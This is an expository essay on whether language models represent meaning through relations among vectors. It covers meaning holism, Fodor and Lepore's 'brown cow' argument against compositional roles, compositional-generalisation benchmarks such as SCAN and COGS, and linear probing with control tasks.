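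Grindrod assumes that language models interpret the sentences they receive, which he admits is controversial. Someone who rejects this assumption can still use language models to show how interpretation could work, much as economists and sociologists use simplified models of cities. Current chatbots also fit the theory only partly, because developers usually train them further on human feedback, which Grindrod and colleagues regard as a departure from learning by distribution alone.

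### If one meaning changes, do they all change?

Meaning holism is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words in the language. The standard objection is that this makes meaning unstable. If the meaning of "cat" depends on every other word, then learning the word "carburettor" changes what "cat" means, and two people with different vocabularies never mean the same thing by "cat". Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, list some consequences: nobody could share a belief with anyone else, translate a sentence, or change their mind. Peter Pagin calls the extreme version, on which any change in a language changes all of it, the "total change thesis".

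Grindrod and colleagues reply that communication requires similar meanings, not identical ones. They measure similarity by a word's nearest neighbours instead of its coordinates, which also lets them compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. To see how unstable such meanings are, they built vectors by counting words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), and then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway (just under 1,500 words).

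Stein's novel uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway's story uses it 3 times. After the story was added, the nearest neighbours of "know" did not change, even in order, and its cosine with "understand" rose only from 0.9523 to 0.9528. But "glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its neighbours had included "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Afterwards they included "saucer", "waiter" and "table", and none of the original nine nearest words remained.

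A larger experiment trained word2vec on a Wikipedia sample of about 143 million words, then trained it again with the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added, which made the text about 15% longer. "Can" kept the same ten nearest neighbours, and only the last two swapped places. "Atomism" appears 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia. It kept seven of its ten nearest neighbours, while "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics" replaced "structuralist", "hegelian" and "dialectics".

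Every cosine listed in the table for "know" moved, so it is strictly an example of total change, but the changes are far too small to matter for communication. The objection relied on the assumption that if every meaning changed, every meaning would change a lot, which isn't true in these models. The result for "atomism" is less secure. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so its neighbour lists might have changed somewhat even if the researchers had trained it twice on the same text, and they don't report that comparison. They also don't say how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed, though they suggest that success may be a matter of degree. For example, someone who says they like peas may notice a misunderstanding only when they are served marrowfat peas.

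### Deciding in advance which relations count

A more serious difficulty is that bare structure is too easy to find. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can learn from perception only the structure of the physical world, meaning its pattern of relations, and nothing about the things that stand in those relations. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only the structure would amount to knowing almost nothing, because any collection of the right number of things has whatever structure one likes.

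The proof is short. Let $A$ be a set of items with a relation $R$ among them, let $B$ be any other set of the same size, and let $f$ pair each member of $A$ with a different member of $B$. Then define a relation on $B$ by copying:

$$R'=\{(f(a),f(b)) : (a,b)\in R\}$$

By construction, $B$ with $R'$ has exactly the structure of $A$ with $R$. For example, suppose people judge "cat" and "dog" to be 1 unit apart in meaning and both to be 5 units from "carburettor". Any three different vectors can match this if we label them with the three words and define a "distance" of 1 between "cat" and "dog" and 5 between the other pairs. The vectors can come from a trained network or a random number generator.

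Compositionality has a similar problem, since an unrestricted function can turn almost any word vectors into almost any phrase vectors, and the remedy is similar too. The researcher has to choose the relation before looking at the vectors. Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, provide a useful notation for what has to be chosen. They define the meaning of a set of symbols $S$ as a collection of distances:

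$$f(S\mid R,d)=\{d(R[s_i],R[s_j]) : s_i,s_j\in S,\ i\neq j\}$$

In their notation, $R$ is the representation, such as the vectors at one layer, and $d$ is the distance measure. They emphasise that the structure is always relative to both. Even a table of word counts has more than one structure, because a researcher can compare its rows (documents) or its columns (words). Once $S$, $R$ and $d$ are fixed, Newman's construction no longer applies. For example, under cosine distance, three vectors have three definite pairwise distances, which may or may not match people's judgements.

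Choosing in advance prevents cheating but doesn't guarantee a good choice. Attention passes vectors through learned linear maps before comparing them, so two vectors close by ordinary cosine may be far apart in the comparison the network makes. If the claim is that a network's own contents come from relations among its vectors, those relations ought to be ones that affect its later computation.

### The argument from "brown cow"

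Fodor and Lepore argue that relational meaning conflicts with compositionality. They criticize the theory that an expression's meaning is its inferential role, or the inferences people are prepared to draw with it. They consider this theory close to the structuralist one, since on both views knowing what "dog" means involves knowing that it excludes "cat" and goes with "animal".

From "brown cow" one can infer "brown animal", because "cow" implies "animal", and "not a green cow", because "brown" rules out "green". Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will also infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. This inference comes from a belief about brown cows in particular, so the role of the phrase doesn't follow from the roles of the words. Since the meaning of the phrase does follow from the meanings of the words, Fodor and Lepore conclude that meanings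 are not roles.

Replacing inferences with probabilities doesn't make this kind of meaning compositional. Suppose a world has 1,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, and 10 of the cows are brown. Nine of the brown cows are dangerous, and nothing else is. A second world has the same numbers of cows and brown things, but its brown cows are all harmless, and the only dangerous things are nine white cows and nine brown bears. The probability that a cow is dangerous is the same in both worlds, and so is the probability that a brown thing is dangerous. But a brown cow has a 90% chance of being dangerous in the first world and no chance in the second, so the probabilities for "brown" and "cow" don't determine the probability for "brown cow".

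| Chance of being dangerous | Fierce brown cows | Fierce white cows and brown bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Brown thing | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Brown cow | 90% | 0% |

The figures for "cow" and "brown thing" are the same in both worlds, so no function of those two figures can give the right answer for "brown cow" in both. Word vectors could have the same problem. If writers often use "brown cow" near "dangerous" but otherwise rarely use "brown" or "cow" near it, a vector learned for the whole phrase would reflect that association, but a sum of the two word vectors might not.

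A defender of role theories could say that only some inferences belong to a word's meaning. The inference from "cow" to "animal" would belong because it is analytic, or true by meaning alone, while the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would not. Fodor and Lepore object that this is circular, because analyticity is itself explained in terms of meaning. It also relies on a distinction between analytic and other truths that most philosophers had given up after W. V. Quine's attacks on it. They grant that compositionality supports a small part of the distinction, since anyone who builds the meaning of "brown cow" out of "brown" and "cow" has to accept the inference to "brown". But this doesn't separate "animal" from "dangerous", because neither word is part of the phrase.

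They are left with three claims that can't all be true: meanings are inferential roles, meanings are compositional, and there is no principled distinction between analytic inferences and the rest. They keep compositionality because they see no other explanation of how people understand new sentences, but they don't say which of the other two claims to reject. If they reject the role theory, the obvious alternative is that "dog" gets its meaning from some connection between the word and dogs.

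The argument shows only that roles don't have to be compositional. In a world without surprising facts about brown cows, the role of "brown cow" might follow quite closely from the roles of "brown" and "cow", and one can check how closely it does in any particular network. Fodor and Lepore doubt that approximate compositionality makes sense, because it seems to imply that someone who understands "John loves Mary" only sort of understands "Mary loves John". But if a rule predicts the vector for "Mary loves John" with a small error, and the vectors for all other sentences are much further away than that error, a later step can still identify the sentence with certainty.

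### Ways of having both

Pagin argued in 1997 that holism and compositionality are compatible. His case depends on separating what gives words their meanings from how the meanings of wholes relate to the meanings of parts. The use of the whole language may determine all the meanings together, and those meanings may still obey a compositional rule. Adding word2vec vectors is a simple example. Every word's vector depends on the entire training text, so the vectors are holistic, but the sum for "brown cow" depends only on the vectors for "brown" and "cow".

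In a later exchange with the philosopher Robert Brandom, Fodor and Lepore themselves similarly accepted that people may have to start from sentences to learn or translate a language, even if the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. However, Pagin's distinction doesn't fully answer the argument from "brown cow", because it leaves open whether the sum of the word vectors agrees with how people use the phrase.

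McCullagh questions what the argument assumes about compositionality. On an "atomistic" reading, all other meanings must follow from facts about single words. On a "finitistic" reading, they need only follow from a finite set of facts, which could include the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous". In a network, this would amount to a general rule plus a list of exceptions. It seems reasonable to call this compositional when the list is short, but the longer the list gets, the more the network resembles one that has memorised its phrases.

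A more thorough way of combining the two ideas is to define the meaning of a word as its contribution to whole sentences. Musil discusses a version by the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, in which two expressions $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have the same meaning $M$ exactly when exchanging them never affects whether a sentence is true:

$$M(\varphi)=M(\psi)\iff \forall x:\ T(x(\varphi))=T(x(\psi))$$

Here $x(\varphi)$ is the sentence formed by completing $\varphi$ with the words $x$, and $T$ is its truth value. In Musil's view, training word vectors approximates this definition by going through a word's contexts a few at a time, treating use in real text as a proxy for truth.

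Hodges's 2001 work on compositionality includes a general theorem about definitions of this kind. Start with a set of expressions whose meanings are already known, such as all the sentences. Count two expressions as synonyms if exchanging one for the other always turns an expression in the set into another expression in the set with the same meaning. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every expression of the language occurs in some expression in the set.
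- Replacing a part by a synonym, where both are in the set, never changes the meaning of a larger expression in the set.
- Such a replacement also never produces an expression outside the set.

If these conditions hold, the known meanings have a compositional extension to the whole language that yields exactly these synonyms. This extension is unique, apart from the choice of objects to serve as meanings. The last two conditions hold automatically when no sentence contains another sentence.

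For the central step of the proof, suppose that "lawyers" and "attorneys" can be swapped in any sentence without changing its meaning. Any sentence that contains "tall lawyers" also contains "lawyers", so changing "tall lawyers" to "tall attorneys" can't change the sentence's meaning. "Tall lawyers" and "tall attorneys" are therefore synonyms too. The same reasoning works for every other construction, so replacing part of an expression with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole, which is just what compositionality requires.

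On this definition, the danger of brown cows poses no problem, because the role of "cow" already includes what the word does after "brown". Fodor and Lepore had assumed that the meaning of "cow" must exclude such information. Including it removes the contradiction, but it turns the meaning of a word into a long list of cases, as in Zadrozny's treatment of "high seas". Someone who has never come across brown cows can't use such a list to learn about them. The theorem proves that relational and compositional meaning are logically compatible. Like the formal definition of compositionality, it doesn't require a short rule for combining words, so only measurements can show whether a network has learned one.

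### Four shapes and two kinds of structure

A small example shows how measurements of the two kinds of structure can come apart. Suppose a vision model represents each of four pictures by a pair of numbers: red square at (0, 0), red circle at (1, 0), blue square at (0, 1) and blue circle at (1, 1). Changing a square into a circle adds (1, 0) whatever the colour, and changing red to blue adds (0, 1) whatever the shape. It follows that

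$$\text{blue circle}=\text{red circle}+\text{blue square}-\text{red square}$$

The distances are regular too. Pictures that share a colour or a shape are 1 apart, while pictures that share neither are 1.41 apart.

Applying the map $(x,y)\mapsto(x+y,\,y)$ to all four points moves blue square to (1, 1) and blue circle to (2, 1). The equation still holds exactly, but blue square is now closer to red circle, which shares neither its color nor its shape, than to red square, which shares its shape.

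If instead blue circle moves to (1.1, 1.1) and the other three original points stay where they are, the equation fails, because it predicts (1, 1). But every pair with something in common is still closer together than every pair with nothing in common.

| Pair | In common | Original | After the map | Blue circle moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | Colour | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
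| Red square, blue square | Shape | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | Shape | 1 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| Red square, blue circle | Nothing | 1.41 | 2.24 | 1.56 |
| Red circle, blue square | Nothing | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Scores for how well an additive rule fits are therefore evidence only about compositional structure, since they stay perfect under a map that rearranges the neighbours. The same is true of reading off a property with a weighted sum, because after the map $y$ still gives the colour and $x-y$ gives the shape. Conversely, methods that only rank the distances, such as some forms of representational similarity analysis, can show the expected pattern of similarities even when the additive rule does not hold exactly.

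The "king" and "queen" arithmetic depends only loosely on both kinds of structure, because the result just has to be nearer to the right word than to any other. All three arrangements of the pictures would pass this test. Even when blue circle is out of place, the prediction is 0.14 from it and 1 from the next nearest picture.

Exact distances are more informative than rankings. For any four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, taken in order around a four-sided figure,

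$$|a-b|^2+|b-c|^2+|c-d|^2+|d-a|^2-|a-c|^2-|b-d|^2=|a-b+c-d|^2$$

The right-hand side is zero exactly when the additive equation holds. After the map, the squared sides add up to 6 and so do the squared diagonals. With blue circle moved, the totals are 4.44 and 4.42, and the difference of 0.02 is the square of the 0.14 error. So a full table of straight-line distances can help test both ideas, but converting the distances to ranks discards the information needed to tell whether the vectors add.

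Four pictures are too few to determine much else. Swapping the red circle and the blue square in the original arrangement leaves all six distances unchanged, so the distances alone can't show which direction represents colour and which represents shape. A larger, less symmetrical set of pictures would usually remove this ambiguity.

The moved point could still follow a compositional rule even though the equation fails. The formula $(x+0.1xy,\ y+0.1xy)$ puts all four pictures in the right place by adding a term for the combination of blue and circle. But with only one such combination, a term of this kind can be chosen to fit any position. With ten colours and ten shapes, an additive rule can predict 81 of the vectors from the other 19, and a rule with an interaction term could also be simple enough for the data to contradict it.

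The same distinction applies when researchers line up the vectors of two models. If a rotation is enough to make the vectors match, the two models have the same distances and the same sums, because a rotation preserves both. If the match requires an arbitrary linear map, the same sums may hold in both models while the distances differ, so the pictures that are most alike in one model may not be the most alike in the other.

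## Behavioural tests on new combinations of familiar parts

Evans's idea was to test a speaker on new sentences, and researchers apply it to neural networks. They train a network on some combinations of parts and measure its accuracy on held-out combinations of the same parts. Success on these is called compositional generalisation. The tests use only the network's output, so researchers don't have to decide which vector represents a sentence or what form the composition function takes.

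### "Jump" and "jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a dataset that pairs commands in simplified English with the sequences of actions that carry them out. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "look opposite left" becomes two left turns and then LOOK. The dataset has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network reads a command and writes out the actions, and its answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right.

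Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. One division was random, and another put the commands with the longest action sequences in the test set. In the best-known division, "jump" occurs in training only as a one-word command that means JUMP, while the other verbs also occur in longer commands such as "walk twice". The test set contains "jump twice" and other longer commands with "jump". A learner that treats "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk", and "twice" as an instruction to repeat the command before it, will translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP. But the training data is also consistent with a rule that "jump" always occurs alone.

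Recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, were almost perfect on the random division and very poor on the other two (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019, *Compositionality decomposed*). The high score on the random division means little, because even with 98% of the commands held out, each test command without a conjunction still occurred eight times on average in the training data, inside longer commands (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*).

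Vegner and colleagues grade such tests on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system has weak systematicity if it can handle new combinations in which every word is in a position it also had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions where they never appeared in training. For example, "dogs chase cats" tests only weak systematicity if "cats" has been both a subject and an object in training, but it tests strong systematicity if "cats" has only been a subject. The random division of SCAN probably tests the weak kind, whereas the "jump" division is meant to test the strong kind, though without embedded clauses.

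The failure on "jump" depends on how few verbs SCAN has. Only "walk", "run" and "look" behave the way "jump" should, which is little evidence that verbs form a general category. When Arkil Patel and colleagues added more verbs to the training data in 2022, transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on the held-out "jump" commands.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

"Jump twice" is clearly a new combination, but most collections of sentences are harder to divide into familiar and new combinations. Daniel Keysers and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with CFQ, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They described each split of the data into training and test sets by two numbers between 0 and 1. Atom divergence measures how much the frequencies of the parts differ between the two sets, and compound divergence does the same for combinations of parts.

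For example, suppose the training set consists of "red square" and "blue circle", and the test set of "red circle" and "blue square". Each of the four words makes up a quarter of each set, so the atom divergence is 0. The sets have no pair in common, so the compound divergence is 1. Keysers and colleagues looked for divisions with low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so that unfamiliar words could not explain a drop in accuracy. They found that mean accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. According to Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation for these networks.

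### New words and new structures

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, is closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical form that lists the things and events in it and shows who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the logical form includes an eating event with the hedgehog as its agent and the cake as the thing affected.

Some of the test cases involve lexical generalisation, in which a word takes on a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training, but the test includes it as an object in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Others involve structural generalisation, in which a type of phrase appears in a new position. A noun with a prepositional phrase is always an object in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but is a subject in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". Transformers reached nearly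 100% on many of the lexical cases and 0% on this structural one. Kim and Linzen concluded that composing structures is harder for these networks than placing words in new roles.

The two other structural cases in COGS use deeper nesting than the training data. They are practically impossible because the correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training, a problem unrelated to composition. The case with prepositional phrases has a milder version of the same problem. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word in the sentence, so low numbers never go with a prepositional phrase in training. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues weakened this pattern by adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front of the sentence, which raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%.

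### Five tests on one artificial language

Hupkes and colleagues argued that no single task can cover everything people mean by compositionality, so they designed five tests. They ran the tests on an artificial language, PCFG SET, whose commands edit strings of letters. "Swap" exchanges the first and last letters, "repeat" writes a string twice, and "append" joins two strings, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. They generated about 100,000 commands and trained on 85% of them. They compared a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring words in small windows) and a transformer with six layers in each of its two halves.

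| | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, similar contexts | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, short commands only | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat", from the training data but left each function in other contexts. The transformer's accuracy was 0.72 overall but only 0.53 on "swap repeat". They suggest that the networks may have learned common pairs of functions as single units. This would work well on the ordinary test set, where every pair is familiar, but fail on a pair that never occurred in training.

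In the productivity test, training commands had up to eight functions and test commands had at least nine. Longer commands offer more chances for error, so a low score alone would not show that the model fails to generalise to new lengths. But the transformer did better on equally long commands when its training included some long ones, so part of the drop comes from lack of experience with that length.

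To test substitutivity, the researchers gave each of four functions a synonym and checked whether swapping the two words changed the network's answer. The transformer's answers matched 98% of the time when both words had occurred in similar contexts, and 90% of the time when the synonym had occurred only in commands with a single function. But answers can also match because the network has learned each word correctly on its own. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, which rule out this explanation, the transformer's answers matched only 34% of the time.

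The localism test checks whether a network works out the inner parts of a command before the outer ones. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", the test first gives the network "prepend B , A", which should produce A B. It then puts the network's answer into the next part of the command, giving "append C , A B", and continues outwards. The final answer is compared with the network's answer to the whole command at once. The transformer's two answers agreed only 54% of the time, although it got 92% of whole commands right. This suggests that it doesn't build up meanings strictly from the inside. But the step-by-step procedure can produce strings longer than the five-letter maximum in the original commands, so unfamiliar inputs may account for some of the disagreement.

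Overgeneralisation means applying a general rule to its exceptions. Children sometimes say "goed" or "breaked", which linguists have taken as evidence that they have learned the rule for the English past tense. Hupkes and colleagues put exceptions into the training data and measured how readily each network applied the general rule to them anyway. The transformer had the strongest tendency to do so, with a score of 0.88.

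The transformer came first on six of the seven rows, but its scores varied widely between rows, so anyone claiming that transformers "are compositional" needs to specify which of these abilities they mean. Hupkes and colleagues didn't tune the networks' settings for the task, and they warn against treating the scores as general facts about the three designs.

### Many ways to build a noun phrase

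Moisio and colleagues dispute that the transformer design causes the structural failures on COGS. They started from another of Wu's experiments, which added sentences such as "A man painting the spaceship froze" to the training data. In their replication, adding phrases like "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from 0% to 32%. When the phrases were added only to subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. If the improvement had come from familiarity with the positions of words and variables in a long subject, adding the phrases only to subjects should have worked just as well.

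Their explanation is that the network has to learn that subjects and objects accept the same kinds of noun phrase, and that seeing the same construction in both positions is evidence for this. They call the number of different constructions that build a given type of phrase its type diversity. "A cat" and "the mice" use the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" uses another. Individual words also count as constructions, so each verb adds to the type diversity of verbs. COGS has a type diversity of about 400 for nouns but only three for noun phrases.

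Moisio and colleagues tested this idea by adding constructions one after another while keeping prepositional phrases out of subjects. Each row below includes all the earlier additions, and each score is the average of 12 training runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Original constructions, extra sentences | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
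| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented constructions | 92.4% |

These additions also made the training data about 60% larger. The first row controls for this by adding the same amount of data using old constructions with new words, and accuracy stayed near zero. The added tenses are another control because they vary the verbs but not the noun phrases, and their four-point gain is well within the variation between runs.

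A larger experiment on SCAN compared words and structures. The researchers made 120 training sets of roughly equal size and, for each set, trained 14 transformers with about a million parameters each. In every set, the verb "jump", the construction "opposite" and a construction that reorders three phrases each occurred only in a simple introductory example. When the training set contained few other items of the same type, accuracy on longer commands was about 0–3% for all three. When it contained many, accuracy rose to 60–90%, and the structures were no harder than the verb.

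Variety elsewhere in the grammar had mixed effects. Adding 90 verb-phrase constructions raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90 extra verbs, probably because the training set stayed the same size and so had fewer examples of each item.

These results also conflict with the conclusion from CFQ. Extra verbs increase both divergences, because they occur in training but not in the test set. Yet accuracy on "jump" rose with compound divergence (correlation 0.94). A high divergence can mean that the test set contains more unfamiliar combinations, as in CFQ, or that the training data became richer while the test stayed the same, as in the SCAN experiment.

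The COGS experiment is strong evidence against the view that transformers can't generalise to new structures, since changing only the training data raised the score from 1.7% to 92.4%. It's weaker evidence that ordinary English would provide enough variety for this, because the last 19 points came from invented constructions. Moisio and colleagues reply that English has many noun phrases their data leaves out, such as "the cat's owner" and "a fire engine". On SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, they raised the average score from 27.7% to 47.7%, but the score on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%. They don't claim that enough variety in the training data would bring transformers to human level.

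### Learning to combine

Researchers can also train a network on many languages instead of adding words and constructions to one. Russin and colleagues call this metalearning, or learning to learn. In the best-known example, from 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages that used the same nonsense words with different meanings. For each language, the network saw a few phrases with their answers and then had to interpret new phrases. After this training, it could interpret a language it had never encountered about as accurately as people who took the same test.

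Memorised word meanings would not help in this set-up, so the result is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn to combine words it has just met. Its bearing on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is less clear. They wanted to know what guarantees systematicity, whereas here the ability comes from thousands of rounds of practice at the skill being tested. A defender of the result can answer that children also get plenty of practice, and that learning is still an explanation. Russin and colleagues lean towards this view, and suggest that training on huge amounts of text may act as a kind of metalearning, which would help explain how large language models handle new combinations.

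### New sequences that do the same old thing

A new combination of familiar operations can have the same answers as one the network has already learned. For example, finding the most common letter in a string gives the same result whether the letters are sorted before or after, so a network that has learned "sort, then find the most common letter" already has the right answers for the reverse order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call such sequences composition equivalent and argue that they account for much of the apparent success in earlier studies.

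They trained small transformers, with three layers of six attention heads each, on 100,000 examples. Each example named a sequence of functions and gave a string of six letters to apply them to. "Direct" models learned to produce only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write out the result of each function.

One set of functions consisted of six random substitution codes, each of which replaces every letter with another. Applying these codes in a different order almost always produces a different overall code. The models trained on 24 of the 30 ordered pairs of different codes. Direct models learned the training pairs perfectly and applied them to new strings with 90–100% accuracy, but they scored exactly zero on the held-out pairs and on sequences of three to six codes. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same task.

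Direct models' accuracy on held-out sequences of the same length rose from zero to nearly perfect once the researchers added a function that does nothing. Moving this function to another place in a sequence of functions makes a new sequence with the same effect. Direct models also did well with ordinary string functions, such as sorting and picking out vowels, where many orders give the same result.

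To test this explanation, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences of six string functions by their effects and controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy rose from a few per cent when no test sequence had an equivalent to between 70% and 80% when every one did. They counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. With a 95% threshold, accuracy was 84% even on test sequences classed as having no equivalent in training, because many of them still matched training sequences on a large share of inputs.

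However, the low threshold produces broad groups, some of which consist mostly of sequences with similar endings, so holding out a whole group may also remove familiar endings from training. The substitution codes avoid this problem, so their zero result is more convincing. But all these experiments used six functions. Moisio and colleagues found failure with small sets of words and constructions but success with large ones, so the test would be worth repeating with 60 codes.

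Pruthi and colleagues also studied module coverage, meaning how well the training data shows each function in the places where the test will use it. They measure the mismatch as

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,\hat P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the length of the sequence and $T_j$ is the function in position $j$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the training and test frequencies agree and grows as they differ more. For example, if a position always holds either "sort" or "filter", equally often in training but with "sort" 90% of the time in the test, it contributes 0.37 to the sum. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. This helps explain why step-by-step models did well on new sequences of the usual length, but did well only near that length when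 the number of functions changed.

### Scale and the problem of unknown training data

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might pass. Pruthi and colleagues group *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, a 2025 paper by Florian Redhardt and colleagues, with work in which success also depends on the training data covering the parts in enough combinations. When Pruthi's team increased their own transformers from three layers to twelve, the pattern did not change. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained Google model with about a billion parameters, and its accuracy again depended on the share of test sequences with equivalents in training. These checks cover a small part of the range of model sizes, and they don't separate the effect of size from that of more varied training data.

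Testing a large pretrained model on SCAN or COGS would not show whether it can handle new combinations. Both datasets are public, so the model may have seen the test items. Even if it hasn't, its training data certainly included sentences with prepositional phrases in their subjects, so "The cake on the table burned" no longer tests a new structure. Pretrained models handle that part of COGS easily. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

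Pruthi and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing versions of one pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3-8B, that were fine-tuned on different data. The models had to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that often contains several people's solutions to the same problem. Pruthi and colleagues chose nine problems with six programs each. The fine-tuning data included four of the six programs for all nine problems, for five of the problems, or for none, while its total size stayed the same.

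Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when the model had trained on other solutions to the same problems, and barely rose otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model wasn't just linking names to outputs. Every version of Llama had the same pretraining, which makes the comparison fair. But the comparison measures the effect of adding equivalent programs, not how much the model could already combine on its own. The programs also differed in structure and in the libraries they used, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

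### From behaviour to representations

Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas nearly all the tests they inspired measure behaviour. Psychologists have met the same problem when testing whether animals grasp "same" and "different". A researcher might show an animal two red shapes and let it choose between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. Some animals chose correctly by responding to how varied each set looked, without comparing the relations.

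Similarly, the direct models that relied on equivalent sequences gave correct answers to new sequences but could not combine the same functions to produce a new result. With the ordinary string functions, even step-by-step models sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate answers.

A well-designed test can rule out the shortcuts its designers have thought of. But passing it would show that a network has systematic representations only if systematic behaviour requires them, which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued and their opponents deny. Vegner and colleagues note that a network that behaved systematically without such representations would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Treating systematic behaviour as proof of the representations therefore assumes that the argument is correct.

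Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a network may represent the parts of a sentence correctly but make a mistake when it writes the answer. For example, SLOG includes the question "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" Its logical form should contain one question mark, in the place of the person who receives the jacket. With the usual order of terms in the logical form, models wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of answers to questions of this kind. When Moisio and colleagues moved the jacket earlier in the logical form, without changing the questions or their meanings, the rate fell to 18.1%.

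Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues found a more direct example in 2024. They trained a transformer on numerical tasks that each combined several hidden factors. The researchers could decode the factors from its activations, but it failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the decoded factors as input. The first network had represented the factors but had not used them to solve the new tasks.

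## Probes and what can be read out of a representation

Kobayashi and colleagues decoded the hidden factors of a task from a network that failed to use them. The decoder in such a study is called a probe, and researchers train it separately from the network.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose the property is a word's part of speech. The researcher runs sentences with known tags through the network, leaves the network's parameters unchanged, and records the vector $h$ for each word at one layer. A linear probe then computes

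$$p(\text{tag}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Here $A$ has one row of weights and $b$ has one constant for each tag, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the correct tags more probable, and the researcher measures accuracy on new sentences. For a numerical property, such as an object's position in a picture, the probe is an ordinary linear regression. Its score is $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for.

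Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the word vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using about 40,000 annotated sentences. The probe correctly tagged 97.2% of words in new sentences. This shows that weighted sums of a vector's entries are enough to tell the tags apart, but not that ELMo itself computes the tags. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on a related method, notes that a probe only tests whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

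Part of a probe's success may be due to the probe itself. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can memorise its tag.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "cats" might always be tagged as a preposition and "chase" as a number. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

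| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the neural-network probe would have done well with almost any tags, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that words are easier to tell apart there.

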